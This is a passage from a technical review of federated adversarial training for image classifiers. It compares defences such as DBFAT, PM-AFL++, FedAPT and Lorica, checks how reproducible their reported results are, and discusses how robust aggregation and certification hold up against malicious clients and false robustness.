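A teacher can greatly improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On both datasets, the PM-AFL++ student was more robust than one trained with PGD and had higher clean accuracy than one trained ordinarily. But the trade-off remains. A student that learned from the same teacher on clean images alone had 9 to 12 points higher clean accuracy than the PM-AFL++ student but very little robustness.

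Agreement with the global model, the part that resembles DBFAT, added 0.15 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 5.1 on CIFAR-100, where it also raised clean accuracy by ten points.

The teacher seems to help most when labels are very unevenly distributed, probably because it has learned classes that a client lacks. When the Dirichlet parameter on CIFAR-10 fell from 1 to 0.1, the clean accuracy of PGD training dropped from 48.48% to 28.82%, while that of PM-AFL++ dropped only from 50.28% to 47.88%. The comparison is not exact, because PGD training used the larger ResNet-18 network.

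Qiao and colleagues also emphasise that clients send up to 73 times fewer parameters per round. That reduction comes from using a smaller network, which any of the other methods could also do. The drop from 200 rounds to 150 on CIFAR-10 is a better measure of what the teacher contributes.

Each client also has to store and run the teacher, which for CIFAR-10 has about 48 million parameters, 150 times as many as the student. A client can save the teacher's predictions for reuse, but new random blends need new predictions. A suitable teacher must also exist. One is easy to find for everyday photographs, but hospitals studying a rare disease may have no robust model to start from. If the teacher learned from centrally collected images of the same kind as the clients' data, the results are little evidence of what federated training could achieve without such a collection.

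### Prompt tuning for vision-language models

*FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Prompt tuning keeps the model fixed and trains only a few additional inputs, called prompts.

Zhai and colleagues focus on what they call the class information gap. If each of ten clients has ten classes out of 100, a client can make adversarial examples only for its own ten, but the finished model has to tell all 100 apart. FedAPT tries to give clients information about the missing classes through a "beacon", a summary of the text inputs from all clients. One round works as follows:

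1. The server sends clients the current text prompt, the beacon and a small network called the generator, which turns the text prompt into prompts for the image side of CLIP.
2. Each client alters its images with three PGD steps to make them match the correct text less well. It then adjusts the text prompt and the generator to restore the match.
3. The server averages the clients' prompts and generators. It updates the beacon to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the clients' new average.

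As printed, the formula for the beacon uses only the last two tokens of each client's text input. These appear to be the learned prompts rather than the class names, so information about classes may reach the beacon only indirectly. In tests, the beacon still raised robust accuracy, by 1.83 points on average when training and test data came from the same dataset and by 3.17 points when a model trained on ImageNet classified images from ten other datasets.

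In the main ImageNet test, each client had ten classes that no other client had, with eight images per class. FedAPT had 28.36% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 15.63% under CW, compared with 19.60% and 4.44% for the best other prompt-tuning method. FedAPT's lead under PGD was 8.75 points with ten classes per client but only 0.7 points with 100 classes. When every client had all 1,000 classes, FedAPT was no better than some simpler methods, and sometimes slightly worse. This supports the explanation that FedAPT works by filling in missing classes.

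Clients send only the prompts, the generator and the beacon, which together are far smaller than CLIP. However, they still have to run all of CLIP to make adversarial examples, which may be too much for a phone.

These results cannot be ranked against DBFAT's. The attack limit was 1/255, compared with 8/255 in the usual CIFAR-10 tests. Zhai and colleagues raised the limit to as much as 3/255, which lowered every method's robust accuracy, but they did not use AutoAttack or include DBFAT.

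### Does DBFAT's lead survive?

Qiao and colleagues compared a new method with DBFAT in both of their papers. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. The new method is FedBAT where the Dirichlet parameter is 0.5 and PM-AFL++ where it is 0.1. The attack limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 32/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Data split (Dirichlet parameter) | Network for PGD training and DBFAT | PGD training | DBFAT | New method |
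|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5, 5 clients | Small | 96.44 / 11.14 | 96.80 / 13.94 | 97.06 / 16.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5, 5 clients | Small | 68.00 / 45.04 | 69.64 / 46.00 | 73.40 / 50.28 |
| SVHN | 0.5, 5 clients | Small | 62.94 / 13.74 | 63.88 / 13.39 | 66.66 / 15.54 |
| Office-Amazon | 0.5, 5 clients | Small | 58.12 / 45.41 | 57.02 / 44.79 | 60.00 / 47.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 5 clients | Small | 43.28 / 20.24 | 44.34 / 19.84 | 45.98 / 20.70 |
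| MNIST | 0.5, 100 clients | Small | 81.04 / 5.04 | 80.80 / 4.72 | 83.20 / 5.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5, 100 clients | Small | 51.28 / 33.28 | 52.24 / 33.00 | 55.24 / 34.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 100 clients | Small | 24.40 / 15.60 | 24.84 / 15.40 | 25.32 / 15.84 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | MobileNet | 91.54 / 0.06 | 93.58 / 0.34 | 94.68 / 23.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | ResNet-18 | 28.82 / 17.22 | 30.82 / 16.64 | 47.88 / 20.22 |
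| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | ResNet-18 | 45.60 / 17.80 | 48.58 / 18.23 | 57.40 / 22.08 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 87.98 / 3.14 | 91.24 / 8.20 | 94.68 / 23.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Small | 26.42 / 17.48 | 33.44 / 17.56 | 47.88 / 20.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | Small | 53.40 / 18.40 | 50.80 / 21.23 | 57.40 / 22.08 |

DBFAT had higher clean accuracy than PGD training in 11 of the 14 comparisons and higher accuracy under AutoAttack in seven. Under AutoAttack, it led by as much as 5.06 points, on MNIST, and never trailed by more than 0.62 points.

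In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, DBFAT had the best clean and AutoAttack accuracy in all nine settings. It was less dominant in Qiao and colleagues' tests. Even excluding their new methods, DBFAT was best on both measures in only two of 14 settings, both on MNIST. FedBAT and PM-AFL++ beat it on both measures every time, though PM-AFL++ had the advantage of a teacher model.

DBFAT's large lead over PGD training on non-IID CIFAR-10 also disappeared in later testing. Zhang and colleagues reported a lead of 37 points in clean accuracy and 12.6 points under AutoAttack. The closest later test also used 100 clients, sampled ten per round and set the Dirichlet parameter to 0.5. In that test, DBFAT led by 0.44 points in clean accuracy and trailed by 0.20 points under AutoAttack. This adds to the suspicion that PGD training went wrong in the original comparison.

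However, the later test may have stopped too early to show DBFAT's full benefit. Its clients went through their data once per round, compared with five times in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If training lasted for the paper's default of 100 rounds, that was about ten passes through the whole dataset. Even ordinary training reached 37.24% clean accuracy, compared with 61.10% in the original paper. When all the models are this inaccurate, differences between methods may be small.

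Qiao and colleagues also had a reason to favour their own methods. They tuned FedBAT's and PM-AFL++'s balance between accuracy and robustness separately for each dataset, but do not explain how they set β for DBFAT, which can be very sensitive to it. If they implemented DBFAT as their 2024 paper describes it, by reweighting the model's raw outputs, they used the version of the formula that can give more attention to safe examples.

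The choice of network can matter more than the choice of defence. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, DBFAT had the lowest average robust accuracy of seven defences without a teacher when all of them used ResNet-18, but the highest when they used the small network. Replacing ResNet-18 with the smaller ResNet-10 raised PGD training's accuracy to 33.28% on clean data and 19.24% under AutoAttack, both higher than DBFAT's with ResNet-18.

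CalFAT's results were just as hard to reproduce. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, its clean accuracy was 17.7 points higher than PGD training's. With the same Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, Qiao and colleagues found it 3.4 points higher with ResNet-18 and 0.4 points lower with the small network. PGD training's clean accuracy also varied, from 46.96% in Chen and colleagues' tests to between 26.42% and 28.82% in Qiao and colleagues'. That gap of about 20 points is larger than most of the differences between methods, so accuracies from different papers cannot show which defence is best.

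## Can one system resist malicious clients and adversarial examples at once?

A server can use a robust aggregation rule while its clients do adversarial training. This combination partly succeeded in the few published tests, but those tests used evenly divided data or only one or two malicious clients. They provide little evidence about cases where clients' data differ strongly.

### Why the two defences may conflict

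Robust aggregation rules work best when honest updates are similar, and adversarial training may make them less similar. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, clients drifted further apart when they trained on stronger adversarial examples. Zizzo and colleagues worried in 2020 that rules which trim updates heavily could remove what a model needs to become robust. They left open whether the two defences could coexist.

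If adversarial training doubled the distances between honest gradients, the minimum error, which is of order δζ², would quadruple. Attackers who keep their gradients within the honest spread to avoid detection could also shift them twice as far.

Large models may not avoid this error as easily in adversarial training as in ordinary training. The earlier theorem for overparameterised models assumes that one model can fit every honest client's data. Even large networks are hard to fit to adversarial examples, so honest clients' updates may still differ at the end of training.

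If an aggregation rule discards an honest client's update because its data is unusual, it also discards what that client learned from its adversarial examples. If only one hospital has images of a rare disease and the rule discards its update, the model could lose both accuracy and robustness on that disease.

In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared honest and malicious clients' models after adversarial training. They used 15 clients with different mixes of classes, including one malicious client that trained on false labels. After ten passes of local training, they reduced each client's trained parameters to three numbers and plotted them. Some honest clients' models had drifted away from the main group and overlapped with the malicious client's, so a rule that judges clients only by their distance from the group could not separate the two.

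Averaging only the models that were close together still gave higher clean and robust accuracy than averaging all of them, so excluding a few honest clients was worthwhile on average, though perhaps not for those clients. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the test with ordinary training, so the test does not show that adversarial training caused the overlap. Also, models that overlap in three dimensions can be far apart in the full set of parameters.

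### Adversarial training with Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Zizzo and colleagues ran the first test of both defences together. They reused the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST set-up from their test with honest clients, in which 51 clients had equal shares of the data. The server used Krum, Bulyan or a version of the trimmed mean that averages the values closest to the median.

Each rule was tested against the largest number of malicious clients it is designed to tolerate, which was 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. The malicious clients used the "a little is enough" attack against the trimmed mean, with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, and against Bulyan, with a shift of 1. Against Krum, they used an attack that makes a model look robust when it is not.

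| Dataset | Rule | No attack: clean | No attack: robust | Attack: clean | Attack: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain average | 99.09% | 90.92% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 99.03% | 92.82% | 93.98% | 46.20% |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 99.06% | 92.71% | 96.57% | 79.01% |
| MNIST | Krum | 97.41% | 81.82% | 88.42% | 81.99% apparent, 0.29% under a better test |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain average | 88.67% | 69.41% | Not tested | Not tested |
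| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 85.07% | 69.07% | 70.02% | 50.54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 88.94% | 69.97% | 78.09% | 60.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 85.49% | 70.02% | 77.33% | 67.41% apparent, 4.19% under a better test |

Without an attack, the defences were mostly compatible. The trimmed mean and Bulyan had robust accuracy about the same as or slightly higher than plain averaging. Krum lost nine points on MNIST but nothing on Fashion-MNIST. This is some evidence against a general conflict between the defences, but only for clients with similar data.

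Under attack, robust accuracy could fall much further than clean accuracy. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, clean accuracy fell by 5 points and robust accuracy by 47. The two drops were similar on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy fell by 15 points and robust accuracy by 19 with the trimmed mean, and by 11 and 10 points respectively with Bulyan.

The results for the trimmed mean and Bulyan are the best that each model reached during training, so they may understate the damage.

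Bulyan kept the most robustness, but Zizzo and colleagues tested it against half as many attackers and a smaller shift. Their comparison therefore does not show that Bulyan would do better than the trimmed mean against the same attack. They also did not attack plain averaging, so it is unclear how much protection either rule added.

### False robustness

The attack on Krum is the most worrying result because an ordinary test would have missed it. Under standard PGD, the corrupted MNIST model scored 81.99%, close to Krum's 81.82% without an attack. A better test, which rescales the model's raw outputs as Hitaj and colleagues did with GAIRAT, lowered accuracy to 0.29%, so the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

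Krum was vulnerable because it adopts one client's update unchanged. The same attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combine values from several clients and so gave the attackers less precise control.

To detect false robustness, a server has to test the model with more than one kind of attack. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 12.64% on MNIST and 33.74% on Fashion-MNIST, so even a black-box test would have revealed the problem. Clean accuracy on MNIST was also nine points lower than without the attack on training, which could have raised suspicion but would not have shown that the model had almost no robustness.

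These tests require labelled data at the server or at clients it trusts. If malicious clients do the testing, they can falsely report good results.

### Certifying a model before accepting it

A robust rule can also fail when too many malicious clients happen to take part in the same round. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them malicious. The server selected five per round and took the median, which tolerates up to two malicious clients out of five. With these numbers, at least three of the five are malicious in about 23% of rounds. Over ten rounds, this has about a 93% chance of happening at least once.

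The server therefore checked each new model before accepting it. One of the checks was certification, which calculates limits on the model's outputs that hold for every permitted change to an image. Unlike PGD, certification does not depend on finding a good attack.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the cat score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 30, which equals 20 for the original image. If each pixel can change by at most 6, the score can fall by at most 2 × 6 + 6 = 18, so it stays positive and the label "cat" is guaranteed. If each pixel can change by 8, the score can fall by 24 to −4, so the label is no longer guaranteed.

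For a neural network, the calculation must go through every layer. Zizzo and colleagues used zonotopes, shapes that represent how values vary together. If x lies between 0 and 1, treating x and −x as separate ranges allows their sum to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A zonotope records that they move in opposite directions, so their sum is exactly 0. The limits still become too wide in a deep network, so certification can fail for an image whose classification no attack could change.

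The server measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee. It also measured certifiable loss, which is how far the calculated limits allow a wrong class's raw output to exceed the correct class's. When no image can be certified, the loss still shows how far the model is from a guarantee.

Zizzo and colleagues compared an honestly trained model with two corrupted ones, one with false robustness and one with a backdoor that makes it misclassify any image containing a particular faint pattern. In the table, the small bound is 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10, and the full bound is 0.25 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

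| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy, small bound | Certifiable loss, full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 33 |
| MNIST | Falsely robust | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 44,000 |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 202 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60.0% | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Falsely robust | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% | 370,000,000 |
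| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41.0% | 15,000 |

Three of the four corrupted models looked more robust than the honest model under PGD, but certification detected all four. The server accepted a new model only if each accuracy was at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certifiable loss had changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skipped the round.

This rule could let the model get worse gradually. Seven successive drops of 10% would more than halve its accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds because they take part at random.

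Certification is reliable for the images the server checks, but an attacker could try to pass the check on those images and leave the model weak on all others. Zizzo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew exactly which images the server used. On MNIST, the server checked 1,000 images, but the attack stalled at 500 and found no solution after 72 hours. As the attacker matched more images, the model also became more robust overall. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not produce a working model, although a larger network might have had enough capacity for it.

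The defence has practical limits. Certifying one complex image can take a few seconds, and the server used only 100 CIFAR-10 images for certification. It also kept 5,000 images from each dataset for the other checks. Each client had a random share of the data, so the test does not show whether honest but unusual clients would cause the server to reject good rounds.

Trusted data can also help a server when most clients are malicious. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only one honest client and an honest server with its own data. The method did much better than Krum, the median and the trimmed mean under label flipping, reversed updates and Gaussian noise. None of these attacks is designed to create false robustness, so the results do not show whether the method would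 detect it.

### Adversarial examples from a participant

A malicious client can also follow the training protocol and attack only with adversarial examples made using its copy of the model. The server then receives no unusual update, so a robust aggregation rule cannot help.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that is harder for the attacker than FedAvg, where the attacker has white-box access. Clients train with FedProx and keep their own local models. The attacker knows only its own model and data, so it makes examples that fool its own model and hopes they will also fool another client's. A single current or former participant can carry out this attack.

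Xiong and colleagues derived a limit on how differently the two models can respond to the same adversarial example:

|L_A − L_V| ≤ ι · η · D · S

- L_A and L_V are the losses of the attacker's and the victim's models on that example.
- ι limits how quickly the loss changes with the parameters, and η is the step size in training.
- D is the sum of the gaps between the two clients' class shares.
- S depends on the size of the gradients and grows with the number of local steps.

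If client A has 85% cats and 15% dogs and client B has the reverse, D is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If their shares are equal, D is zero and the models should respond identically. The proof supports multiplying by S, but the printed theorem adds S, which would leave a gap even between clients with identical class shares.

The bound suggests that heterogeneity gives clients some protection, and the experiments partly support this. Attacks succeeded less often when the two models were further apart. The gap between their losses also tended to grow with the difference in class shares, with a rank correlation above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other.

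In practice, this protection was almost completely ineffective. Xiong and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 10 or 100 clients, two network architectures and four gradient-based attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every reported case, including those with non-IID data.

Their defence combines adversarial training with an input filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split an image into simple patterns with different strengths. A learned mask changes those strengths to weaken the patterns that attacks exploit, and the client then rebuilds the image. Clients train the mask together with the model, giving equal weight to original and adversarial images. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the four attacks.

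| Dataset and split | Network | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: under attack | With the filter: clean | With the filter: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 93.53% | 78.01% | 92.62% | 79.87% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WideResNet | 85.97% | 78.22% | 86.40% | 82.50% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG11 | 86.14% | 45.14% | 83.56% | 49.89% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | WideResNet | 74.50% | 45.68% | 77.49% | 54.11% |
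| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 95.69% | 42.93% | 95.67% | 45.55% |
| SVHN, IID | WideResNet | 95.69% | 54.90% | 95.50% | 56.48% |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG11 | 93.56% | 27.38% | 94.05% | 28.48% |
| SVHN, non-IID | WideResNet | 90.75% | 23.22% | 92.00% | 24.99% |

Adversarial training provided most of the protection, and the filter added between one and eight points. Both were much less effective on non-IID data. So although differences between clients may make an attack slightly harder to transfer, they weaken the defence far more.

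These accuracies are not comparable with the AutoAttack results for DBFAT, because the attacker here does not know the victim's model. An attacker who knows the model, or who designs an attack to evade the filter, would probably do more damage. The clients in these tests also sent honest updates during training, so the results measure resistance to adversarial examples but not to malicious clients.

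### Sylva and Lorica

Qi and colleagues designed Lorica to resist both malicious clients and adversarial examples. It extends Sylva, their 2025 method for adversarial training with large pre-trained image models. Sylva has no defence against malicious clients.

Sylva and Lorica both use low-rank adapters. The client freezes the pre-trained model and adds small trainable matrices to it. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix has about 590,000 parameters. A rank-4 adapter keeps that matrix fixed and adds to it the product of a 768 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 768 matrix, which have 3,072 parameters each. Sylva trains both small matrices, while Lorica trains only one.

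Clients share the adapters but keep their final layers, the classifiers, local, as in the earlier designs with personal layers. In a test without malicious clients, sharing only the adapters gave higher clean and robust accuracy than sharing the whole model.

Lorica's server combines the adapters as follows:

1. It finds the five other clients whose adapters are closest to each client's. A search structure called a ball tree avoids having to compare every pair.
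2. It gives a client more weight if these neighbours are close.
3. It divides the clients into clusters and takes the median of each parameter within a cluster. It then measures how far each client is from that median.
4. It discards clients that are unusually far away for their cluster and averages the rest, also taking account of how much data each has.
5. It computes a separate trimmed mean for each cluster, which gives clients a second reference suited to data like theirs.

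Suppose five clients in a cluster are at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0 from the median. The middle distance is 1.2, and the typical deviation from it is 0.1. If the server allows three such deviations, it sets the limit at 1.5 and discards the fifth client, whether or not that client is malicious.

Clusters can protect honest clients with unusual data if several of them have similar models, but they could also protect attackers who send similar updates. If three of the five clients in a cluster collude, they can control its median, and their closeness to each other raises their weights. This is an inference from the procedure, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding attackers who imitate honest updates may escape detection.

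During training, each client minimises a loss with three parts. The first is the error on adversarial images, with more weight for rare classes. The second compares the predictions for original and altered images, much as TRADES does. The third keeps the client's adapter close to a blend of the global and cluster adapters. Afterwards, each client retrains a few selected layers on clean images to recover some accuracy.

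The experiments with malicious clients used 15 clients, of which only one or two (5% to 15%) were malicious. These attackers either flipped labels or used MPAF, an attack that sends manipulated updates. Qi and colleagues compared Lorica with Sylva, to which they added a median or a trimmed mean. They found that Lorica had higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. They present these results only in charts, so the exact margins are unclear.

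The clients also had nearly the same mix of classes. Qi and colleagues split the data using a Dirichlet parameter of 10. If this applies to each class, two random images from one client belong to the same class about 11% of the time on CIFAR-10, barely more than the 10% for IID data. The experiments are therefore a weak test of how the method handles differing client data, the problem that motivated the clustering.

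Exact figures are available for tests without malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized vision transformer, Lorica had 60.83% clean accuracy and 57.52% accuracy under PGD attack. Sylva had 59.03% and 55.03%, and DBFAT had 53.56% and 44.94%. Each client was tested on data with its own mix of classes, which suits methods that give each client its own classifier.

Some of the baseline results are hard to explain because accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images. For PGD training with FedAvg, it rose from 39.25% on clean images to 42.50% under PGD, and on the traffic signs from 60.17% to 68.98%. An attack should not improve a model's accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The attacks may have been too weak, or the two accuracies may not be directly comparable.

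Lorica's convergence guarantee relies on a strong assumption. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

2F₀/(sT) + Ls(π² + b²)

Here F₀ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, s is the step size, and L limits how quickly the gradients change. π² is the variance of the honest clients' combined update, and b² limits the average squared difference between that update and the filtered result. With smaller steps and enough rounds, the whole bound approaches zero.

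This does not contradict the minimum error of order δζ² that no method can avoid, because Qi and colleagues assume that the filtered result equals the honest clients' result on average. Under this assumption, if the honest update is 1.0, malicious clients can push the result to 0.9 in one round and 1.1 in the next, but they cannot keep it at 0.9. The "a little is enough" attack creates exactly this kind of steady bias. The guarantee therefore applies only if the filter removes that bias, and Qi and colleagues do not prove that it does.

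### Could DBFAT use a robust rule?

In principle, a server could replace the plain average in DBFAT with centred clipping or another robust rule, since clients send only ordinary updates. No one appears to have published a test of this combination. Qi and colleagues included DBFAT only in their comparisons without malicious clients.

The divergence term in Zhang and colleagues' loss could make a successful attack last longer, because it pulls honest clients towards a corrupted global model's wrong answers.

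Suppose the corrupted global model gives a dog photograph only a 10% probability of being a dog, and an honest client trains on an altered version with the correct label. If the example has a weight of 1 and β is 1.5, DBFAT's loss is lowest when the client's model predicts about 39% dog. The client would therefore learn to call the image a cat despite the correct label. If the global model had given the photograph an 80% probability of being a dog, the prediction with the lowest loss would be about 89% dog.

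A robust rule might not correct this error in the next round. All the honest clients receive the same corrupted model, so their updates could shift in the same direction, leaving no outlier for the rule to detect. This is an inference from the loss, and nobody appears to have measured how strong the effect is.

A single round in which malicious clients make up at least half the sample could be enough to start the problem. DBFAT's original tests sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. If 20 of the 100 were malicious, this would happen in about 2.5% of rounds, and the chance of it happening at least once in 100 rounds would be about 92%.

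The same loss term could also help because it encourages clients to agree with one shared model, which may make their updates more alike and attacks easier to detect. A useful test would run DBFAT with and without this term, using the same robust rule and strongly non-IID data, and measure robustness with AutoAttack.

Among the other methods from the previous section, SFAT gives more weight to clients that report a low adversarial loss, so a malicious client could gain influence by reporting a falsely low loss. In FedBAT, a malicious client could send false feature averages. CalFAT's correction uses only a client's own label counts, so it adds no new way for one client to influence another's loss. CalFAT would therefore be simpler to combine with a robust rule, but its accuracy under AutoAttack would still be low.
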